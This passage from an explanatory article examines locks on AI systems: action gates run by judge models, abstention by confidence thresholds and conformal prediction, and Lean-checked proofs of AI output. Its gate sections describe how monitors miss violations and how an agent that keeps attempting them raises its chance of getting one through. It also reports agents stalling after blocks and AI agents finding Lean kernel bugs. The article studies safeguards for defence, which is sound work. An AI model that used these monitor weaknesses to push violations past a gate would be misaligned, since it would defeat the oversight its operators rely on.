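If both conditions hold, the gate works by blocking only the action that would break the rule. To see why the first condition is necessary, suppose an agent can break a rule without any single action breaking it. At each step the agent might still go on to comply, so a gate that never blocks compliant behaviour must allow the step. The gate therefore allows every step, and the agent breaks the rule.

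One such rule is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate cannot check whether a confirmation will follow. If the gate allows the payment, the money is gone even if the confirmation never comes, but blocking it may stop an assistant that was about to confirm. A missing confirmation could always arrive later, so the rule is never definitively broken.

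Designers can get around this by reversing the order and requiring a confirmation before each payment, which a gate can enforce. They can also hold the payment in a queue until the confirmation arrives, although Ray classes this as a more powerful mechanism than a gate. Or they can check the agent's plan before it starts. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, converts a plan into a map of every path it could take and rejects the plan if any path ends without the required step. This check shows that the plan includes a confirmation, but not that the confirmation will succeed.

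Another of the assistant's rules forbids it to email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. A violation of this rule does become final, when the email is sent. The gate can check the list without error, but whether a message contains personal data depends on what the message means. A message that mentions "the patient we discussed on Tuesday" might identify someone to one reader and not to another. Only a judge can decide such cases, and judges make errors, so the gate cannot enforce the rule exactly.

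Rules can also be hard to check for mistakes. Ray proves that if the language for writing rules is expressive enough, no program can always determine whether a given rule would ever block anything. A program can do this for a simpler language that still covers spending caps and a ban on sending messages after the user withdraws access.

### Misses and false blocks

A judge usually scores each action for how risky it looks, and the gate blocks everything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false blocks. Ray applies a classical result from statistics to show that, for any given miss rate, no rule or combination of judges using the same information can push the false-block rate below a certain minimum. A gate that has reached this limit can improve only if it receives better information. Anthropic, for example, strengthened auto mode mainly by giving the judge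 more context, such as whether the code an agent was about to publish would be public. The miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

Even a gate with a low false-block rate can block many harmless actions, because nearly everything an agent does is harmless. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are violations, and a gate misses 2 percent of violations and wrongly blocks 5 percent of harmless actions. On average, the gate will block 9.8 violations and about 500 harmless actions, so fewer than 2 percent of its blocks will be correct.

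The table compares this gate with auto mode, using the rates that Anthropic measured and the same assumption of 10 violations in 10,000 actions.

| Gate | Miss rate | False-block rate | Violations missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate in the example | 2% | 5% | 0.2 | 500 | 1.9% |
| Auto mode, quick verdict only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.7 | 849 | 1.1% |
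| Auto mode, both verdicts | 17% | 0.4% | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |

The judge's second look removes about 95 percent of the false blocks and lets through one more violation. That may be worthwhile if the violations are untidy edits to a program, but not if each one could empty a bank account. False blocks can also make a system less safe, because people tend to switch off a lock that keeps interrupting them, as the designers of the fighter jets' ground-collision system feared.

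The chance that a violation gets through also grows if an agent keeps trying. If a gate misses 2 percent of violations and each attempt is independent, an agent that attempts 20 violations has about a one in three chance of getting at least one through. This is a good reason to stop an agent after repeated blocks, as auto mode does.

Ray tested gates on a small agent in 949 test runs. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. One gate cut that to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. With a more lenient gate, which blocked 12 percent of calls, 30 attacks succeeded, a reduction that could be due to chance. Some attacks succeeded only when a gate was on. Blocking an action changes what the agent does next, so developers have to run the agent with the gate to measure the gate's full effect, and can't work it out from recordings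 of an agent running without one.

### What the agent does after a block

People want an agent that finishes the job without breaking the rules, but a gate can only prevent violations. Three studies from 2026 measured both task completion and rule-breaking in simulated customer-service work, such as changing flights or returning purchases, and their results differed widely.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had one language model plan each step, propose the action and judge the proposal. If the judge rejected an action, the agent received the objection and could try again. After three rejections, the gate let the last proposal through, which is the opposite of a fail-safe. This happened in fewer than 2 percent of runs. The study tested two fairly small models over 2,970 runs.

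In the best case, the gate caught 94 percent of forbidden actions. But the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without a violation in most settings, and never more than 5.3 percent. After nearly 85 percent of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and stalled or repeated itself. The gated agents also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

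In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used fixed rules instead of a judge. In their simulated airline, the booking software carried out any properly formed request, even if the airline's policy forbade it. Of the failures they observed, 78 percent left a wrong entry in the database without an error message. They added four short programs that looked up the relevant records before each change. One blocked cancellations that the fare rules did not allow.

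With a small model, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With a stronger model, it rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but the researchers have not repeated that result. Blocking a forbidden change could improve the agent's performance because the change would have ruined the task.

Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation rule, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. The baggage rule was right in only 2 of its 42 blocks. The gates brought no improvement in a simulated shop whose software already refused forbidden requests. The design also had a weakness, because the agent's request went ahead unchecked if one of the programs crashed. Reddy and colleagues chose this to avoid extra false blocks.

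*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with a plan checked in advance. The agent first writes a plan, and a program verifier checks every path through it against the written rules. In one example, the plan for cancelling a reservation checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours but not whether any of the flights have already departed. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent has done anything, and the agent repairs it. While the agent works, a monitor checks each tool call against the same rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan to see which steps remain open.

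On 207 tasks with four models, agents using Soteria completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as agents using the best alternative. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 46.5 to 90.4 percent on the retail tasks. However, no model completed more than 19 percent of a set of longer computer tasks. Running the agents on the customer-service tasks also cost about two to seven times as much with Soteria as without it, because the agent wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

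There were no violations, which the design should guarantee because the monitor enforces the same written rules that define a violation. When He and colleagues tested the parts separately on 50 airline tasks, agents with verified plans but no monitor broke the rules 12 times with one model and 22 times with another.

Much of the difference between these studies' results existed before anyone added a gate. With no gate, Sah and colleagues' agents completed at most 2.6 percent of tasks without a violation, compared with 20 to 52 percent for He and colleagues' agents on similar work. The studies used different models and defined violations differently. Sah and colleagues counted any use of a made-up customer or order number as a violation, and this accounted for nearly all of the larger model's violations in the shop. Reddy and colleagues checked only whether the database was correct at the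 end, so an agent could break a procedure and still succeed.

The gates also gave the agents different kinds of help. An objection from the judge was seldom enough to help the small models that Sah and colleagues tested recover. Soteria's agents had a checked plan to return to, which probably made recovery easier, but no study has varied only this feature. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, notes that the finding about the verifier tax rests on a single study, and it gives most of the field's main claims the lowest rating for certainty.

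They consider writing the rules the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 25 to 34 percent of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language. He and colleagues had a language model draft Soteria's rules and then checked them by hand, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. They still found wrong and missing rules when they reviewed the results.

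## Withholding answers the system is not sure of

Another kind of lock lets the system answer only when it is likely to be right. It is meant for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a made-up date, which a gate can't stop because they break no rule that software could check. The system attaches a confidence score to its answer, and separate software compares the score with a threshold. If the score is too low, the software withholds the answer or passes the case to a person, which is called abstention. Abstention differs from refusing a dangerous request because the system abstains when it may not know the answer, whatever the answer might be used for.

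The confidence score can come from several places. A program that classifies images usually produces a probability for each label. Designers can prompt a language model to rate its confidence in words, or run the same question twice and use software to check whether the answers agree.

### Chow's rule

Where to put the threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with no answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for machines that recognise patterns. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right. Answering then costs 1 − p on average, and abstaining always costs c. The system should answer when 1 − p is no greater than c, or in other words when

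p ≥ 1 − c

For example, if a clerk can settle a doubtful invoice for $5 and a wrong payment costs $100, then c is 0.05 and the software should decide only when it is at least 95 percent likely to be right. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of abstaining can vary from case to case. A hospital might set a lower threshold at night, when a specialist's time is harder to get.

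The rule doesn't need an exact probability. If c is 0.2, the software only has to determine whether p is above 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But the score has to be on the correct side of the threshold. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that 80 percent of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. If only 60 percent of them are correct, the software still answers, at an average cost of 0.4, twice the cost of abstaining.

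### Coverage and selective risk

An abstaining system's performance has two measures: coverage, the share of cases it answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

The table shows both for 1,000 cases handled by an imaginary system with calibrated scores. The system gives 500 cases a score of 0.99, 200 a score of 0.95, 150 a score of 0.80, 100 a score of 0.60 and 50 a score of 0.40. The last column shows the total penalty, counting 1 for each error and 0.1 for each abstention.

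| Threshold | Answers | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 115 | 100% | 11.5% | 115 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 85 | 95% | 8.9% | 90 |
| 0.7 | 850 | 45 | 85% | 5.3% | 60 |
| 0.9 | 700 | 15 | 70% | 2.1% | 45 |
| 0.97 | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% | 55 |

Each increase in the threshold lowers both the risk and the coverage. The total cost is lowest at 0.9, the threshold given by Chow's rule when c is 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.97 halves the selective risk but withholds another 200 answers, 190 of which were right.

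A language model's accuracy and how often it abstains each mean little alone, since a system that never answers makes no errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that researchers should report both. A model with 85 percent accuracy that abstains 5 percent of the time behaves differently from one with the same accuracy that abstains 40 percent of the time, but current rankings do not distinguish them.

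### Conformal prediction

If the scores are badly calibrated, a threshold of 0.9 may let through far more errors than the table suggests. Conformal prediction avoids this by setting the threshold from the system's scores on past cases with known answers. The usual version, split conformal prediction, uses separate cases for training and for setting the threshold. An older version uses all the data for both but requires refitting the model many times, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains.

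Suppose a program identifies marks on the skin as a mole, a wart, eczema or melanoma, and its designers want the right label to be ruled out in at most 5 percent of cases. They proceed as follows:

1. They train the program and then leave it unchanged. They set aside 999 photographs that it has never seen and whose correct labels they know.
2. For each photograph, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct label. A high score means the program did badly.
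3. They rank the 999 scores from lowest to highest and take the 950th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For each new photograph, the program calculates the same score for every label and keeps the labels that score 0.7 or less. These are the labels to which it gives a probability of at least 0.3.
5. If exactly one label remains, the program gives it as the answer. If several remain, or none, it passes the photograph to a doctor.

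If a program that classifies photographs of skin rates one as 90 percent likely to show a mole, it answers "mole." If it rates mole at 50 percent and melanoma at 40 percent, it keeps both labels as possibilities and leaves the decision to a doctor.

The rank comes from a formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). For n calibration cases and an error target α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 1,000 × 0.95, or 950. With fewer than 19 cases and a 5 percent target, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of cases, so the program can't rule out any label.

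This works because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score for the correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the correct label remains on the list. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) gives the general result that, if no scores are tied, the chance that the correct label remains is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/n, here between 95 and 95.1 percent.

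This argument holds even if the program is poor. A poor program will have high error scores on the calibration cases, so the threshold will be high, several labels will usually remain, and doctors will see most of the photographs. Ray similarly points out that gates can meet a conformal guarantee by blocking everything.

The guarantee is an average over all cases, including those the program hands over. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns against confusing it with the selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases the program answers. If the program answers 400 of 1,000 cases, the guarantee allows it to rule out the correct label in about 50 of the 1,000, and all 50 could be among the 400 it answered. The selective risk would then be 12.5 percent.

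An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the program works badly. If it rules out the correct label for 3 percent of 900 patients with light skin and 23 percent of 100 patients with dark skin, the total is 50 in 1,000, exactly on target. Designers can calibrate separately for each group if they know the groups in advance and have enough cases from each. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can extend the guarantee to every individual case without assumptions about how the data arise.

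The 95 percent is also an average over the calibration sets the designers might have drawn. With 999 cases, the error rate that results from the set they actually drew will usually be between about 3.7 and 6.4 percent.

The most serious limit is that new cases must resemble the calibration cases. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee depends on this resemblance, not on the model being correct. If the clinic buys a new camera or starts seeing younger patients, the 950th score may no longer be the right threshold, and the method gives no warning of this.

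### Why language models guess

Language models often give confident, plausible but false answers, known as hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage.

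Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests score that as 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a right answer usually scores 1. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even that guess scores more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that one gave partial credit for "I don't know" and the rest gave none. Developers choose training methods and models by their scores on such tests, so they end up favouring models that guess.

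Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above t, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then scores

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only if p is above t. With a 75 percent threshold, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, which does not fit its own formula.) At 90 percent the penalty is 9. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with t equal to 1 − c.

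The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The last two rows of the table show the models' scores under the two scoring rules.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
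| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Selective risk | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. When both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8 percent against 20.2), so its lower accuracy in the first comparison came from declining to answer. Even when it could decline, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

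They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With GPT-5, this cut accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, but raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a 1-point penalty. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer judged on accuracy would therefore get a worse result by adopting this method. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved scores at every penalty level, including zero. The experiment shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from it.

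### How well models know when they are wrong

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions had answers that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers graded the models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90 percent sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options, and stating 25 percent each time, scores 0.1875.

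Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, scored 0.367. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so these models must have been badly overconfident to do worse than random guessing. The best models tended to be underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they stated 25 percent confidence but were right more often than that.

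The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning and about 0.12 with more. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench (2025), an earlier test that found that training models to reason could make them worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions.

Models also differ greatly in how often they withhold an answer when given the option. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe and could reply "NA" for unfamiliar ones. The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5 percent for GPT-5-nano to 92 percent for a small Llama model. A model that always replied "NA" would have had a perfect score, so the test does not measure whether models answer when they can do so correctly.

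Stating the penalty for wrong answers had limited benefit in a 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 generally abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Newer models have since replaced these four and may score differently.

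Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether smaller models follow a stated threshold. The study used 12 versions of four open models, all far smaller than the leading commercial ones. With a threshold of 75 percent, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent should have made the models abstain more, but the abstention rate fell by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the added line and ignoring the threshold. They barely used the threshold even when the question included the probability that their answer was correct.

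An instruction to abstain is therefore a poor lock, because it depends on the model to carry it out. Moon also tried a threshold in separate software. The model first answered every question, then judged in a new conversation whether its answer was right. The software used questions with known answers to convert this judgement into a probability, and withheld the answer if the probability was too low. With this design, raising the threshold can never lead to more answers. It clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50 percent when the software was calibrated on the test questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 75 percent. Separate software applies the threshold consistently, but its probabilities still have to be calibrated for the questions people ask.

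### Passing uncertain cases to doctors

Chow's rule requires a known penalty for abstaining. When a system hands a case to a doctor, that penalty depends on how often the doctor is wrong about such cases. If doctors find the same cases hard, handing those cases over may help little.

Dvijotham and colleagues at Google described a system called CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). CoDoC works alongside an existing AI system that reads medical images and gives each one a score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease). CoDoC does not process the images itself. It learns from past cases, using only the AI system's score, the doctor's opinion and whether the patient had the disease.

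CoDoC uses these records to estimate whether the AI system or the doctors were more reliable in each range of scores. Suppose that in past cases scored between 0.3 and 0.4, the AI system was right 80 percent of the time and doctors were right 90 percent of the time. CoDoC would pass new cases in that range to a doctor. It would accept the AI system's reading in ranges where the system had the better record, typically at very low or very high scores.

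The researchers tested CoDoC on records from breast cancer screening in the United Kingdom, where two specialists read each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. Compared with that procedure, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25 percent and the doctors' workload by 66 percent without missing more cancers. They also tested it with five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays for tuberculosis. With three of them, it reduced false alarms by 5 to 15 percent without increasing the share of cases missed.

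These are large gains for a method that leaves the underlying AI system unchanged, but they were measured on old cases. The doctors had given their opinions during ordinary work, when they saw easy scans as well as hard ones, and they might perform differently if they saw only the cases the software could not settle. Like a conformal threshold, CoDoC's rule for when to rely on the software or a doctor is based on past patients, so a hospital with different equipment or patients would need to check it against its own records first.

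## Accepting only outputs that come with a machine-checked proof

A confidence threshold still lets some wrong answers through. For certain kinds of output, designers can require more than confidence, because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, whether it came from an expert, a lucky guess or a liar.

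Designers can use mathematical proofs to check answers that have no quick test. In a fully written-out proof, each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check the steps one at a time without any insight into the subject. An untrusted system can therefore produce an answer together with a proof that it is right, and a small trusted program, the verifier, checks the proof. If the proof is faulty or missing, the lock rejects the answer and stays in its safe state, in which nobody uses the output.

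### Proof-carrying code

George Necula, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, set out this idea for software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). He wanted computers to run strangers' programs safely, even inside the operating system, where one bad instruction can crash the whole machine. An example is a packet filter, a short program that decides which incoming network data to pass on. The method works as follows:

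1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as "the program may read the incoming data but may write only to its own small area of memory".
2. The stranger writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The owner's computer reads the program and works out a logical statement that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes exactly this statement.
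5. The computer runs the program at full speed, with no further checks.

If someone alters the program in transit, step 3 normally produces a different statement, which the old proof doesn't fit. If the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys the policy. One check before the program runs is enough, whereas a gate has to check every action during the run. In experiments with packet filters that Necula and Peter Lee published in 1996, the check took a few milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than ones that were checked as they ran.

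Writing the proofs in step 2 was the hard part. It required an expert or a specially built compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for the machine), which limited the method mostly to simple policies. Language models can now write long proofs. The owner doesn't need to know how a model produced a proof, because the checker in step 4 examines only the proof itself.

### How Lean checks a proof

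Many AI-written proofs use Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. In Lean, every object has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. To check a proof, a small program called the kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement the author claimed to prove. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, describes this comparison as the most important step in checking that a proof is correct.

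Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states that, for any two propositions P and Q, if h is a proof that both are true, then "Q and P" is true. The second line is the proof. Since h proves "P and Q", `h.right` proves Q and `h.left` proves P. The rule `And.intro` joins two proofs in the order given, so the line proves "Q and P". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it. If `h.left` came first, the line would prove "P and Q", and the kernel would reject it.

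People rarely write long proofs directly in the form that a proof checker reads. They use tactics, programs that search for the steps and assemble the proof. According to Lean's manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten the system's soundness, because the kernel still checks whatever they produce. The same applies when a language model writes the proof.

The Lean manual classifies unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious and recommends checking them with a tool named comparator. A trusted person writes the statement to be proved in a separate file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data that cannot run code, and checks that it proves that statement. The table lists what people still have to trust.

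| Part of the trusted base | How it could be wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | It means something other than its readers think | Experts read it and every definition it uses |
| The axioms, which a proof may assume | One of them is false, or stands in for a missing step | Lean lists the axioms behind each proof, and only three are standard |
| Lean's logic | Its rules allow a contradiction | Mathematical proofs that the rules are sound if set theory is |
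| The kernel | A bug makes it accept a false proof | Several kernels by different programmers |
| The sandbox and comparison tool | The submitted code interferes with the check | A second comparison tool, and checks on the exported data |
| The compiler, operating system and hardware | They run the checker incorrectly | Repeated checks on other machines and in other programming languages |

Kernel bugs are a real risk. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents are very effective at finding weaknesses in Lean, including in its kernel. Lean's creator published two reports on such bugs in August 2026, and the developers responded by shipping four additional kernels. One was Lean4Lean, which Carneiro's paper of the same name (2024) had presented as the first complete alternative to the official kernel. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in the others,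 but a flaw in Lean's logic would defeat them all.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is about the distribution of prime numbers. The zeta function takes in complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). According to the hypothesis, it equals zero only when its input is a negative even number or has a real part of exactly 1/2.

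On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. It built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge credited Claude with the crucial steps. He also wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

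Ordinarily, an admission like this would be a reason to doubt a proof. But Alpöge had released the whole argument as 17 million lines of Lean, so other people could check it without relying on his explanation or on Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The communities applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics:

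1. **Is the statement right?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's official kernel and several independent ones, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

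The first test was easier because the statement was older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described work on the statement the year before, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen wording that was easier to prove.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a detailed log of the checks. The proof has 175,187 files and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent kernel checked it in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. Two older versions of the kernels returned no verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof, which is the correct behavior for a checker that cannot read its input.

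Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, and Claude had also written one of the kernels, but the checks did not rely on Claude alone. Other people compiled the code themselves, kernels that Claude had not written accepted the proof, and Sutherland published the files and commands so that anyone could repeat the test. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Lean's checker also works very differently from Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that modern AI models are statistical, while the checker follows the rules of logic literally.

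One team cut the proof to about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of its original length, according to Datta (2026) in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. The kernels had already accepted the long version, so the short one mainly gives people a better chance of understanding the proof.

Someone who distrusts both Claude and Anthropic can therefore rely on the Riemann hypothesis being true. Number theorists have proved many results that assume a generalised version of it. Alpöge's code proves that version for Dirichlet L-functions, so results that need it only for those functions no longer depend on an assumption. But the checks do not explain why the hypothesis is true. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,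 2026).

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45 percent came with some Lean code. The next day the company withdrew three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the two that depended on it. It also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports.

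None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew had Lean code, so a rule of releasing only results with a complete machine-checked proof would have held all three back. It would also have held back more than half of the manuscripts, including many that may well be correct. OpenAI had warned readers that some of the unverified results might contain errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said that the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

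A paper could also come with Lean code that did not prove its main theorem. Xena counted 290 results with code, and in about 38 of them the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proved only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the Lean code could easily have assumed that the kernel had checked the main result.

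The code can also prove the right theorem with a different argument from the paper's. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. Readers can therefore rely on the result, but they cannot assume that the kernel has checked the paper's argument.

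### Programs that come with proofs

For software, the AI system writes a program and a proof that the program satisfies a safety specification or a description of what it should do. The lock rejects any program without a valid proof.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 12,504 specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many of the proof steps automatically, while Lean usually requires the author to supply more of them. These results are more than a year old, and models have since written Lean proofs millions of lines long, so the rates are probably much higher now.

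Claude wrote con-leche, one of Lean's new kernels, along with a proof that it is consistent, which means that everything it accepts holds in a mathematical model built from set theory. A human expert, Joachim Breitner, supervised closely. De Moura reports that the proof rules out false results caused by programming mistakes in the kernel, and that con-leche executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking all of Mathlib. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and people also have to trust the official kernel, which checked the proof.

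A proof about a program's source code does not cover the compiler that turns it into machine instructions, so a compiler bug could still cause errors. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and used a separate tool to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it affected both versions.

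Amazon takes a less demanding approach with Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved security properties of the model. They then tested whether the software customers use behaves the same way as the model, as Lean's website describes. The proof covers the model in every case, but the software has only been tested against the model, so the two could still differ on an input nobody tried.

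### Gaps in the specification

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so any harm the specification fails to rule out can still happen. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that each number in the output must be no larger than the next. This program meets the specification:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []
```

It ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the proof is trivial and the kernel accepts it. The table shows what happens with the input 3, 1, 3 when the customer adds further requirements. The correct output is 1, 3, 3.

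| The specification requires | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| Numbers in order | An empty list |
| Numbers in order, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Numbers in order, same length, and the same values appear in both lists | 1, 1, 3 |
| Numbers in order, and each value appears as often as in the input | None |

The last specification allows only the correct output. But it does not limit how long the program may take, so a program that needs a thousand years to sort a long list would pass.

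Sorting is an easy case, because everyone agrees on what the result should be. Mathematicians make similar mistakes with subtler definitions. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement as written is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that error because nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, since the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

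Even without its proof, a theorem's statement can also be too long to read comfortably. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, has a machine-checked proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

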